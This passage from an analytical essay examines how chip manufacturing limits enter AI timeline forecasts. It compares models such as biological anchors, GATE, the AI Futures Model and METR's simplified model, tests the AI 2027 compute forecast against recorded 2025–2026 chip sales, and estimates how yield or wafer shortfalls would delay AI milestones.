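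GATE also sets two absolute limits on hardware. The first is a maximum for computation per dollar, which users can change, and improvement slows as hardware approaches it. The second is a heat limit, which makes usable compute level off near 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Epoch AI derives that figure from chip physics and 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's January 2026 data could perform about 4.5 × 10^29 operations a year. The heat limit is more than 400 million times higher, so it doesn't affect forecasts for the 2030s.

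### Counting wafers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the wafer count in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and asked how many wafers it would take to train such systems and have them do 10% of the world's work. They assumed chips 100 times as powerful as an H100, with 50 on each wafer. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of wafers to more than a billion, so they gave seven possible totals equal weight and guessed the chance that industry could supply each one.

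| Wafers needed | Annual production, if chips last five years | Growth needed for 15 years | Chance of achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% a year | 90% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% a year | 50% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% a year | 10% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% a year | 5% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | Over 85% a year | 2% |

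The average is 51%, which falls to 46% after including the power plants needed to run the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied that figure by nine other probabilities to get an overall chance of 0.4%, so chip supply accounts for only a small part of their pessimism. They were more pessimistic about cost, giving a 16% chance that AI would work for less than $25 an hour.

Yield appears in a footnote about how much a large fab can produce. At a 75% yield, a wafer with room for 64 Nvidia A100s gives 48 working chips, close to the 50 used in the main calculation. Yield hardly affects the result, because the number of wafers required rises tenfold from each row of the table to the next. Interpolation between rows suggests that perfect yield would raise the 51% to about 52%, and half the assumed yield would lower it to between 46% and 47%. The calculation leaves out packaging and memory production.

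AI's annual wafer use has already passed the table's 200,000 row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. By 2025 the four largest US designers were using roughly 380,000. If AI's wafer use now grew at only 25% a year, it would pass 2 million around 2033. Assigning a 99% chance to the 200,000 row and a 90% chance to the 2 million row would raise the average to about 58%.

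They also made waiting time depend on the size of the order, which none of the other models do. A customer can rent ten GPUs in seconds. A cloud company needs weeks or months to install 1,000, and Nvidia needs months or years to arrange production of another 100,000. An order for 10 million takes three to five years because it requires new fabs. They used this idea to inform their guesses but did not write an equation for it.

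### Growth rates written in advance

More recent models put most of their detail into AI research and treat compute as an input. In the AI Futures Model, the leading developer's compute follows a projected series. Part of that compute trains models, and another part limits how many experiments the developer can run. The series grows more slowly after 2030, but events in a simulation don't change it. A shortage of memory or N3 wafers can therefore appear only if the user lowers the series by hand.

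The model's forecasts became much earlier in early 2026, but not because of chips. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and another's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecasters cited new measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, a faster growth trend in that length, and the quality of recent coding agents.

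A later 2026 update added two ways to estimate when automated coding will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. It also added an explicit simulation of the leading model's training, which slows takeoff somewhat and lets users test policies that restrict compute. The compute series had not changed since December 2025, although one forecaster had come to expect more investment. In those months, N3 wafers had become the scarcest input and TSMC had announced record investment.

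Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR built a reduced version with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, uses these equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v·(ln(C·S) − ln E)))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v sets how quickly the fraction rises from there. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research output responds to labour and compute, and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve.

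Compute (C) enters the model twice, because it is used to run experiments in the first equation and makes AI more capable in the second. Kwa's ranges give it 65% to 88% of the combined exponent, so research output depends more on compute than on labour. But C is a fixed series that grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, matching the growth Epoch AI measured over the year to November 2026. Annual growth then falls linearly from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058.

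Kwa tested how the median date responds to each uncertain parameter and found that only β and v matter much. He did not vary the compute series, so the test does not show whether chip supply matters. His text suggests that it does. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress "hits a wall", and his description of a wall includes slower growth in compute and labour from about 2030.

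Europe 2031 projects compute for a scenario and has no equation for AI progress. It has world AI data-centre capacity, in gigawatts, growing by a factor of 3.4 a year in the past and about 2.2 now, slowing to 1.25 as early as 2031. Five annual growth factors falling evenly from 2.2 to 1.25 would multiply capacity by 14, slightly more than the twelvefold rise in the forecast.

The slowdown comes from EUV lithography machines, which also set an upper bound on output. Europe 2031 says memory and packaging will keep output below that bound but gives no figures for them. It treats chip supply as a binding limit, since it expects more data centres in Europe to draw chips from other regions without adding to the world total.

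Kwa and Europe 2031 both follow the AI Futures Project, yet they reach the same growth rate 27 years apart. Some of the difference comes from what they measure. Gigawatts leave out efficiency improvements, and a leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's. In the AI 2027 compute forecast, for example, the leading company's share rises by half each year through 2027. If that continued, 1.25-fold world growth in 2031 would give the leader 1.9-fold growth, very near Kwa's figure for that year. But the share could not keep rising at that rate for long, since a 10% share would exceed 75% after five years. Beyond the early 2030s, Kwa's series would require faster world growth.

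### The models side by side

| Model | What stands for compute | Growth or equation | Can supply limit it? | Yield, packaging or memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Spending × computation per dollar | Price halves every 2.5 years, spending slows to 3% a year after about $200 billion | No, only budgets can | None |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | World spending × share in largest run × computation per dollar | World spending doubles every 3 years | Yes, through that rate, a hardware delay and ceilings | None |
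| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | Wafers | Seven levels of need, with a guessed chance of meeting each | Yes, 51% chance of enough wafers | 75% yield in a footnote |
| GATE (2025) | Stock of compute | Cost rises steeply with the speed of growth, 30% of stock lost a year | Through cost, an efficiency ceiling and a remote heat limit | None |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Leading developer's compute | Projected series, slower after 2030 | Only if the modeller lowers the series | None |
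| METR (2026) | Compute series | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then 2 falling to 1.25 by 2058 | Only if the modeller lowers the series | None |
| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts of AI data centres | About 2.2 times a year, falling to 1.25 by 2031 | Yes, through EUV machines | Packaging and memory named, without figures |

### Reasons for leaving the factories out

A forecast that extends a past trend already includes the effects of past yield problems. Sales of AI computing power grew quickly between 2023 and 2026 despite a packaging shortage, Blackwell's redesign and Samsung's long failure to qualify its HBM with Nvidia. A model that extended this growth and then subtracted an allowance for low yields would count ordinary problems twice. Only unusually severe problems, or a year without any, would justify an adjustment.

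The adjustment is hard to estimate anyway, because companies keep their yields secret. Nobody outside them has a series of accelerator yields to fit a curve to, so a yield parameter would mostly reflect the modeller's own guess. Kwa argues more broadly against detail, since complex models can be more accurate but are also more sensitive to their assumptions and easier to overfit. His eight-parameter model reproduced the AI Futures Model's main conclusions fairly well.

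The strongest reason is the size of the other unknowns. Going from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's range for die yield, from 50% to 85%, multiplies output by 1.7. Other quantities in these models are uncertain by far more:

- In the Open Philanthropy report, reducing the median training requirement for AGI from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations brings the median date forward from 2043 to 2034. Davidson's list of the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed includes no limit on chip production.
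- Kwa allows the efficiency gain needed to go from 50% to 73% automation to be anywhere from 4.5-fold to 67-fold.
- He found that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether longer tasks become progressively easier to reach, could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* supports extrapolation more directly. After examining investment, data, hardware and energy, it concludes that exponential growth in compute can continue to 2030. If so, simulating the supply chain adds little to a model of the next few years.

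### When a trend stops being a guide

These arguments justify leaving out yield more than leaving out capacity. A trend summarizes the supply chain well only while its causes persist, and one of the main causes of recent growth, AI's rising share of advanced wafers, cannot persist. Without that rising share, growth between 2024 and 2025 would have been about 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold. A model fitted to 2023–2025 also reflects years when packaging or memory limited growth in chip supply, and packaging capacity can grow three times as fast as N3 and N5 capacity.

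Models that estimate chip supply from spending are least reliable during a shortage. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. During such a shortage, a model like biological anchors overstates supply unless its modeller also raises the price of computation. GATE handles shortages better, at least in getting the direction of the effect right.

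If every simulation uses the same compute series, the range of dates omits uncertainty about chips, even if it is wide for other reasons. Some researchers have begun to vary the series. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues for slower growth, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) replaces a steady trend with OpenAI's own spending projections.

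Adding constraints can also make a forecast worse. Davidson accounted for fab construction but forecast growth that was too slow, because he did not foresee how far buyers could work around fab limits. A calculator for a Stanford University course errs in another way, by setting the growth of compute supply equal to the slowest growth rate among chips, memory, energy and networking. Suppose chips grow 45% a year and memory 15%, but the world starts with twice the memory its chips need. Memory would not run short for three years, yet the calculator would limit growth to 15% from the start. A usable model has to track how much of each input exists as well as how fast it grows.

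A group of hardware researchers argued in 2026 that a single total for compute is becoming misleading. Analysts usually count a chip's peak speed, but well-tuned workloads typically use 35 to 50% of it, and others use as little as 10 to 20%. The variation in use is wider than the plausible range of die yields, so better software could add more usable compute than better yields would. The researchers propose a separate model for each type of chip, with its own limits on design, manufacturing and deployment.

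Their best example for chip supply is Groq's processor, which keeps its data in memory built into the chip and uses no HBM, so an HBM shortage would not limit it directly. But this memory takes up a lot of chip area, so a large model needs many of these chips, and many wafers to make them. If these chips became common, a forecast that applied the GPU's memory limit to all accelerators would underestimate supply, and one that ignored the number of wafers they need would overestimate it.

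The proposal is at an early stage and has not yet produced a forecast to compare with the simple trend. It also acknowledges that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028 and that extrapolation may not cause large errors before then. The AI Futures Project's first-quarter update gives two median dates for automated coding, mid-2028, at the end of that period, and mid-2030, after it.

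## The AI 2027 compute forecast against what happened

Romeo Dean's well-known *Compute Forecast* supplies the chip numbers for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Dean published it in April 2025, so it can be tested against most of two years of events. The forecast tries to account for limits on chip factories. It makes a separate judgement about wafers, packaging and memory, and includes an allowance for manufacturing difficulty that partly represents yield.

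### How Dean built the forecast

Dean multiplied two growth rates. Chip efficiency, which he defined as computing power per unit of silicon area, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a trend he took from Epoch AI. Chip production, measured as the total area of AI silicon, grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. Together they give a factor of about 2.25 a year, enough to raise the world's stock of AI compute from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

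| | 2024 (estimate) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| AI silicon produced, in H100-sized dies | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| H100e produced | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| H100e in stock | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The 1.65 comes from packaging and memory, which Dean expected to be the scarcest inputs. Manufacturers had expanded both CoWoS and HBM production about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC planned to increase CoWoS capacity only 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK hynix projected similar growth in demand for HBM. Dean expected both to grow faster than that, doubling each year. He then divided by 1.2 a year because the products were becoming harder to make, which left about 1.65, close to the companies' own figures.

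### What the 1.2 stands for

Dean attributed the 1.2 figure for packaging to lower yields, changes to production lines and a coming move to 3D packaging. He attributed the same figure for memory to taller stacks, as makers went from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. He gave no calculation for the figure.

Such an allowance was reasonable in April 2025. Blackwell's packaging had failed the year before, and TSMC had lost output while it converted CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L. But Dean applied the 1.2 factor every year, so it compounds to 1.73 over three years. If the factor represented only yield losses, a packaging yield of 97% in 2024 would fall to 67% in 2026 and 56% in 2027. TSMC reported CoWoS yields above 98% in 2026. An HBM yield of 80% in 2024 would fall to 56% in 2026, but Samsung's HBM4 reached 80% that August.

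Low yields slow growth only if they fall from one year to the next. If each year's new product started with the same low yield, output would be lower throughout but would grow just as fast. For yield to divide growth by 1.2 indefinitely, each generation would need a lower yield than the one before.

A yield curve would have given a different path. If yield averages 75% in a generation's first year and 90% in its second, as in the earlier two-year example, switching to a new generation divides output by 1.2, and the next year's improvement multiplies it by 1.2. The table applies this to Dean's other assumptions, with new generations in 2025 and 2027.

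| Treatment of difficulty | H100e produced in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 1.2 every year | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Yield curve | 11 million | 36 million | 88 million |
| No deduction | 13 million | 36 million | 106 million |

The yield curve agrees with Dean in the first year and exceeds his forecast by more than 40% in each of the next two.

Memory gives the 1.2 better support, mostly because stacks are getting taller rather than because of yield. A 12-layer stack contains 50% more memory dies than an 8-layer one. At a 99% success rate per layer, the taller stack's lower yield adds only about 4% to the dies required. Each working stack therefore requires 1.56 times as many memory dies, an increase of 1.25 times a year if the change takes two years. Chiam and colleagues reported that Google's TPU v8AX and Amazon's Trainium3 were both moving from 8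 to 12 layers. A forecaster could calculate the difficulty added by the extra layers from published product plans, without knowing anyone's yields.

### Production in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 5.3 million H100e sold in 2024 and 9.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025. For the last quarter, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. The total for 2025 is therefore about 14.2 million, or 29% more than Dean forecast.

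The two counts use slightly different definitions. Dean weighted each chip's operations by the bit length of the numbers it handles, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares only 8-bit operations, though this rarely changes a chip's rating much. Dean also left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20 and TPU v5e. Applying his cut-off to Epoch AI's data lowers the 2024 total to 4.7 million, close to his estimate of 5 million, and changes the 2025 total by less than 1%.

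Errors in the sales estimates could account for some of the gap. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. Amazon's numbers are the least certain, and Voronoi's figure for Amazon's last quarter is 43% below the one Epoch AI published in January 2026. Cutting Amazon's earlier quarters by the same percentage would lower the year's total by only 0.4 million. Nvidia's own count of Blackwell shipments was higher than Epoch AI's, so using it would widen the gap again.

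There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Continuing that growth from the last quarter of 2025 gives 33 million H100e for 2026, and multiplying the 2025 total by 2.5 gives 35 million. The 2026 total would fall short of Dean's 25 million only if sales grew less than 1.8-fold from 2025.

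| | Dean's forecast | Record or projection |
|---|---|---|
| H100e produced in 2025 | 11 million | About 14.2 million |
| H100e produced in 2026 | 25 million | 33–35 million if recent growth continued |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | 53–55 million sold, 33–42 million operating, on the same assumption |
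| CoWoS capacity, 2024 to 2025 | Doubles | About 2.1-fold |
| HBM supply, 2024 to 2025 | Doubles | About 1.9-fold in revenue |

The 2025 stock figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of chips running at the end of 2025 depends on how long they take to install. It was about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Dean's stock is close to a running total of chips produced, so the fairer comparison is with the number sold, which was about a tenth above his forecast.

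His projection for the leading developer was closer. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which implies about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million. The AI Futures Model takes the leading developer's compute as its input, so an error in the world total affects it less than the 29% gap suggests.

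### Where the 2025 forecast went wrong

Dean's estimate of chip efficiency was very accurate for 2025. Excluding the H20, the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's data for the first three quarters contained about 4.8 million dies of roughly H100 size and supplied 5.9 million H100e, or 1.23 H100e per die. Dean had forecast 1.22 for the whole industry. If other companies' chips were similar, the world produced about 11.6 million H100-sized dies in 2025, not 9 million.

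He was also right about the growth of packaging and memory lines. Average CoWoS capacity rose from about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Micron estimates that the HBM market nearly doubled, but that estimate measures revenue, so it also reflects prices.

The error therefore came from the 1.2 that Dean included as an allowance for yield. Without it, his method gives 13.4 million H100e for 2025, within 6% of the recorded figure, and 36 million for 2026, slightly above the projection from recent growth.

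Manufacturing difficulty may still have been important, even though manufacturers had one good year. The four largest US designers used just over 60% of the world's HBM at the end of 2024 and 97% a year later, partly because export controls had cut off Chinese buyers. That shift offset much of the extra memory each accelerator needed, and it cannot happen again. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50 to 60% in 2027, well below the doubling Dean assumed before his deduction.

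Demand also grew faster than the AI 2027 compute forecast predicted, which gave suppliers more reason to expand. The forecast put spending on AI data centres at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

### The claim that wafers would not run short

Dean called wafers "very unlikely to bottleneck" AI chip production over the following three years. He estimated that accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, and noted that those lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. He wrote that accelerators would need no more than about 40% of the combined capacity by 2027, even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. Four doublings from 3% give 48%, but the 15% annual expansion he expected from TSMC would reduce that share to 27%.

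The usual figures for the N3 shortage of 2026 aren't directly comparable with Dean's assumptions, although the shortage seems to refute them. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI took just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, including processors and networking chips. Dean counted only accelerators, as a share of N5 and N3 output combined. The next table compares his assumptions with estimates for both nodes together.

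| Year | Dean's assumptions, with 15% capacity growth | Estimated AI share of N5 and N3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 7% |
| 2025 | 9% | 10% |
| 2026 | 16% | 18–35% |
| 2027 | 27% | Up to 44% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are Epoch AI's shares for the four largest US designers. The low figure for 2026 assumes that their wafer use grew 2.2-fold again while capacity grew by 25%. The high figures are deliberately generous. They assume N3 output of 175,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 and use SemiAnalysis's N3 shares, which include processors and networking chips. They also include as many N5 wafers as the four designers used on N3 and N5 together in 2025. The high figure for 2027 also assumes that N3 stays the same fraction of combined capacity.

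By Dean's measure, accelerators were very close to his forecast in 2025 and probably stayed below 40% in 2026. TSMC expanded capacity at these two nodes faster than he predicted, but wafers still became the scarcest input.

Part of the explanation is that Dean treated N5 and N3 as one supply, although a chip designed for N3 cannot use an N5 wafer without a new design. In his efficiency forecast, he expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200 and attributed a factor of 1.7 to the move to N3, so he should also have checked whether there would be enough N3 wafers.

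That check alone would not have revealed the shortage. N3 makes up about 44% of the combined capacity in the generous calculation above. If every accelerator had moved to N3, Dean's path would have required about 36% of N3 capacity in 2026 and 62% in 2027, which still looks manageable. The larger mistake was treating the rest of the capacity as available. Phone and PC makers were using most of it, and accelerator companies could get more wafers only by outbidding them or waiting for new fabs. The spare capacity Dean cited existed when he wrote, but N3 lines were full by the end of that year.

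Yield had little to do with this error. Dean's wafer calculation did not account for die yield, but N3 capacity ran short because too many products needed it at once.

### Effect on the total

Dean was wrong about wafers, but production in 2026 was on course to exceed his forecast despite the shortage, partly because Nvidia could keep making Blackwell on an N5-family process. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin that year. Each Blackwell die supplies only about 1.26 H100e, so average efficiency in 2026 may have fallen short of Dean's 1.64, with a larger number of dies making up the difference.

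The shortage probably did limit output. In SemiAnalysis's larger scenario, a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers would have been enough for 1.5 million more TPU v7s. At 2.3 H100e each, that is about 3.5 million H100e, or roughly a tenth of projected 2026 production. Suppliers would also have needed more packaging and memory.

Production could still reach Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, even if wafer supply limits growth. If cumulative sales reached 53 to 55 million by the end of 2026, manufacturers would need to produce another 45 to 47 million in 2027, about 1.3 to 1.4 times the projected output for 2026. If wafer supply grew by 25% and efficiency by 35%, output would rise to 1.7 times the 2026 level, bringing the total to about 109 to 115 million.

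Dean's misjudgement about wafers matters more for forecasts that continue into the 2030s. He expected wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year, but only after 2027. TSMC is now expanding N3 and N5 at that slower rate. Wafers became scarce about two years earlier than he expected, after output rose faster than he had forecast.

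## How much a manufacturing shortfall would delay AI milestones

Suppose an AI milestone requires a certain amount of computing power, and developers' compute grows by a factor of g a year. If a manufacturing problem permanently removes a share s of that compute, developers have to wait until growth replaces it. Over a delay of d years, growth multiplies compute by g^d. The loss multiplies it by 1 − s, so developers are back where they would have been when g^d × (1 − s) = 1. Solving for d gives:

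delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g

If compute grows 1.25-fold a year, a 20% loss delays a milestone by exactly one year, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. At the 2.25-fold annual growth in the AI 2027 compute forecast, the delay is about three months.

| Lasting loss of compute | Growth of 2.25 times a year | 1.7 times | 1.25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 months | 2.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 20% | 3.3 months | 5 months | 1 year |
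| 33% | 6 months | 9 months | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 10 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |

The middle growth rate combines TSMC's 25% annual expansion of N3 and N5 with Dean's 35% annual improvement in computing power per unit of silicon. If capacity expands at that pace but chips stop improving, growth falls to 1.25 times a year.

If a forecaster assumed a die yield of 85%, the top of Epoch AI's 50–85% range, and the actual yield was 50%, the supply of dies would be 41% smaller than expected. If dies were the scarcest input and yield stayed at 50%, the shortfall would delay AI milestones by eight months at 2.25-fold annual growth, or by a year at 1.7-fold annual growth.

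These delays also build up gradually, because a yield problem affects only new chips. If production and the stock of installed chips both grow 2.25-fold a year, a 20% cut in production leaves the stock 11% smaller after a year than it would have been without the cut. With 1.25-fold growth, the stock is only 4% smaller.

### Late ramps and slower growth

Most yield problems are temporary. Suppose a new generation of chips starts with yields so poor that world output falls by a third, then recovers steadily over a year. If the stock of compute grows 2.25-fold a year, it is about five weeks behind schedule at the end of that year. The lost output is never made up, but it becomes a smaller share of the growing stock, so the lag shrinks to two weeks a year later and one week the year after. With 1.25-fold growth, the lag is about seven weeks at the end of the recovery year and still almost five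 weeks two years later.

If every new fab opened six months late, the compute from those fabs would arrive later, and AI milestones that depend on it would slip by up to six months, regardless of how fast compute was growing.

A fall in the growth rate does far more damage, because the gap keeps widening. This table shows how long developers would wait for a given increase in compute:

| Increase in compute | Growth of 2.25 times a year | 1.7 times | 1.25 times |
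|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8 years | 4.3 years | 10.3 years |
| 100-fold | 5.7 years | 8.7 years | 20.6 years |

If compute grows by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 2.25, a milestone that needs ten times today's compute arrives a year and a half later, and one that needs 100 times arrives three years later. Slow fab construction can keep growth this low for as long as it continues, but yield would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

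### A model of AI progress under slower compute growth

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated what slower growth would do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

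Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiments.

When E grows at a constant logarithmic rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate. If C and E also grow together, the time horizon's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Slowing compute growth from 2.25 to 1.5 times a year halves compute's logarithmic growth rate, so the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

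The delay formula counts only physical compute, a problem the Whitfill model helps with. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of chip supply, effective compute would grow 3.75 times a year even with physical compute growing 1.25 times. A 20% loss of chips would then delay milestones by two months instead of a year. But if better algorithms come from experiments, losing chips also sets back the algorithms. In the Whitfill model, this setback eventually offsets the reduction in delay from algorithmic progress, and the delay returns to a full year.

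Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share nearly the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The model predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for family and benchmark. That rose to 95% when they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. Ten times more compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8.

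The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the line bends slightly downwards at the top. The three researchers didn't consider the test decisive. It also checks only the first equation, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether chips or researchers limit the discovery of better algorithms.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and on the assumption that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In this forecast, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

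| Milestone | Delay relative to the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. If the bend in the data is real and extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Allowing for human researchers' contribution makes less difference. On the researchers' estimates, halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

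The slowdown in this forecast comes from one company's budget, so the forecast delays are not estimates of what a chip shortage would do. A shortage would cause delays of this size only if it cut growth by the same amount for the same length of time.

The starting trend is also out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised 2026 data, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of compute. Even a temporary burst of faster growth would move some milestones to before 2028, too early for the projected slowdown to delay them.

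### Why larger increases take longer

Epoch AI expects slower growth for a different reason. In its lead-time essay, it argues that investors will not commit trillions of dollars at once, since nobody knows what the returns will be. They will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and wait to see what each step earns. The wait gets longer as the sums get larger, because bigger orders require things that take longer to build.

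| One AI company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a fab substantially upgraded | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced fab built | 4–5 years |

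Investment rises tenfold four times between $30 million and $300 billion, and the lead time rises by four to five years. That supports Epoch AI's estimate of about one extra year per tenfold increase, though eight months seems to be the main estimate in a caveat at the end of the essay, with four months as an optimistic alternative.

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI has $15 billion of compute in 2025 and grows it by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, its compute would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5 times a year. The five-year delay depends on added lead times accumulating as compute grows by almost two orders of magnitude.

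Yield plays a small part in this argument. Epoch AI counts lead time up to a point somewhere between a fab's first chips, when yields may be very low, and full production. If a poor ramp adds six months to a 4.5-year project, the project takes about a ninth longer.

So far, spending has not slowed as the essay predicts. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2 times in Epoch AI's example. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, and one company can temporarily grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. AI companies and their suppliers also don't always wait for returns before taking the next step, as with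 SK hynix's advance contracts for 2027 and 2028.

The part of the argument about physical lead times has held up better. TSMC's record investment in 2026 will produce most of its wafers in 2028 and 2029, and N3 customers could not escape the shortage in the meantime by paying more.

### Whether software could make up for missing chips

The Whitfill study assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. It acknowledges that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster on existing chips. If such a singularity can happen, new fabs matter much less.

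An appendix to the study adds researchers to the second equation, and its numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Labour gets a weight α of about 0.67 in research, and λ/β is about 0.95. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and effective research labour grows as A^m. Progress then accelerates only if:

α × (λ/β) × m > 1

The first two terms multiply to 0.64, so m has to exceed about 1.6, which means each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to triple effective research labour.

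If doubling efficiency only lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI, m is 1 and progress slows down. But better algorithms also make each copy more capable, and a more capable researcher may do the work of several weaker ones. Nobody has measured m well, and the other two numbers are rough estimates from OpenAI's data, so this calculation cannot settle the question.

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors forecast relied on spending and chip prices, but she now gives much more weight to software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine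 times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises her rough estimate for today to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly if better AI keeps adding to research labour.

In her formula, progress still depends partly on chips. In a similar model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This implies that doubling progress with a fixed number of chips takes 3.5 times as much labour, the same figure that METR (2026) guessed in a July note on Anthropic. If labour is unchanged, losing 20% of the compute for experiments slows software progress by about 10%, so a year's progress takes 13 months. If half the compute is lost, it takes 16 months.

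AI systems that do research run on chips, so a chip shortage can reduce research labour as well as experiments. In simulations with METR's simplified model that reach near-complete automation around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. Fast automation makes existing chips more productive, but it also creates more uses for each chip.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

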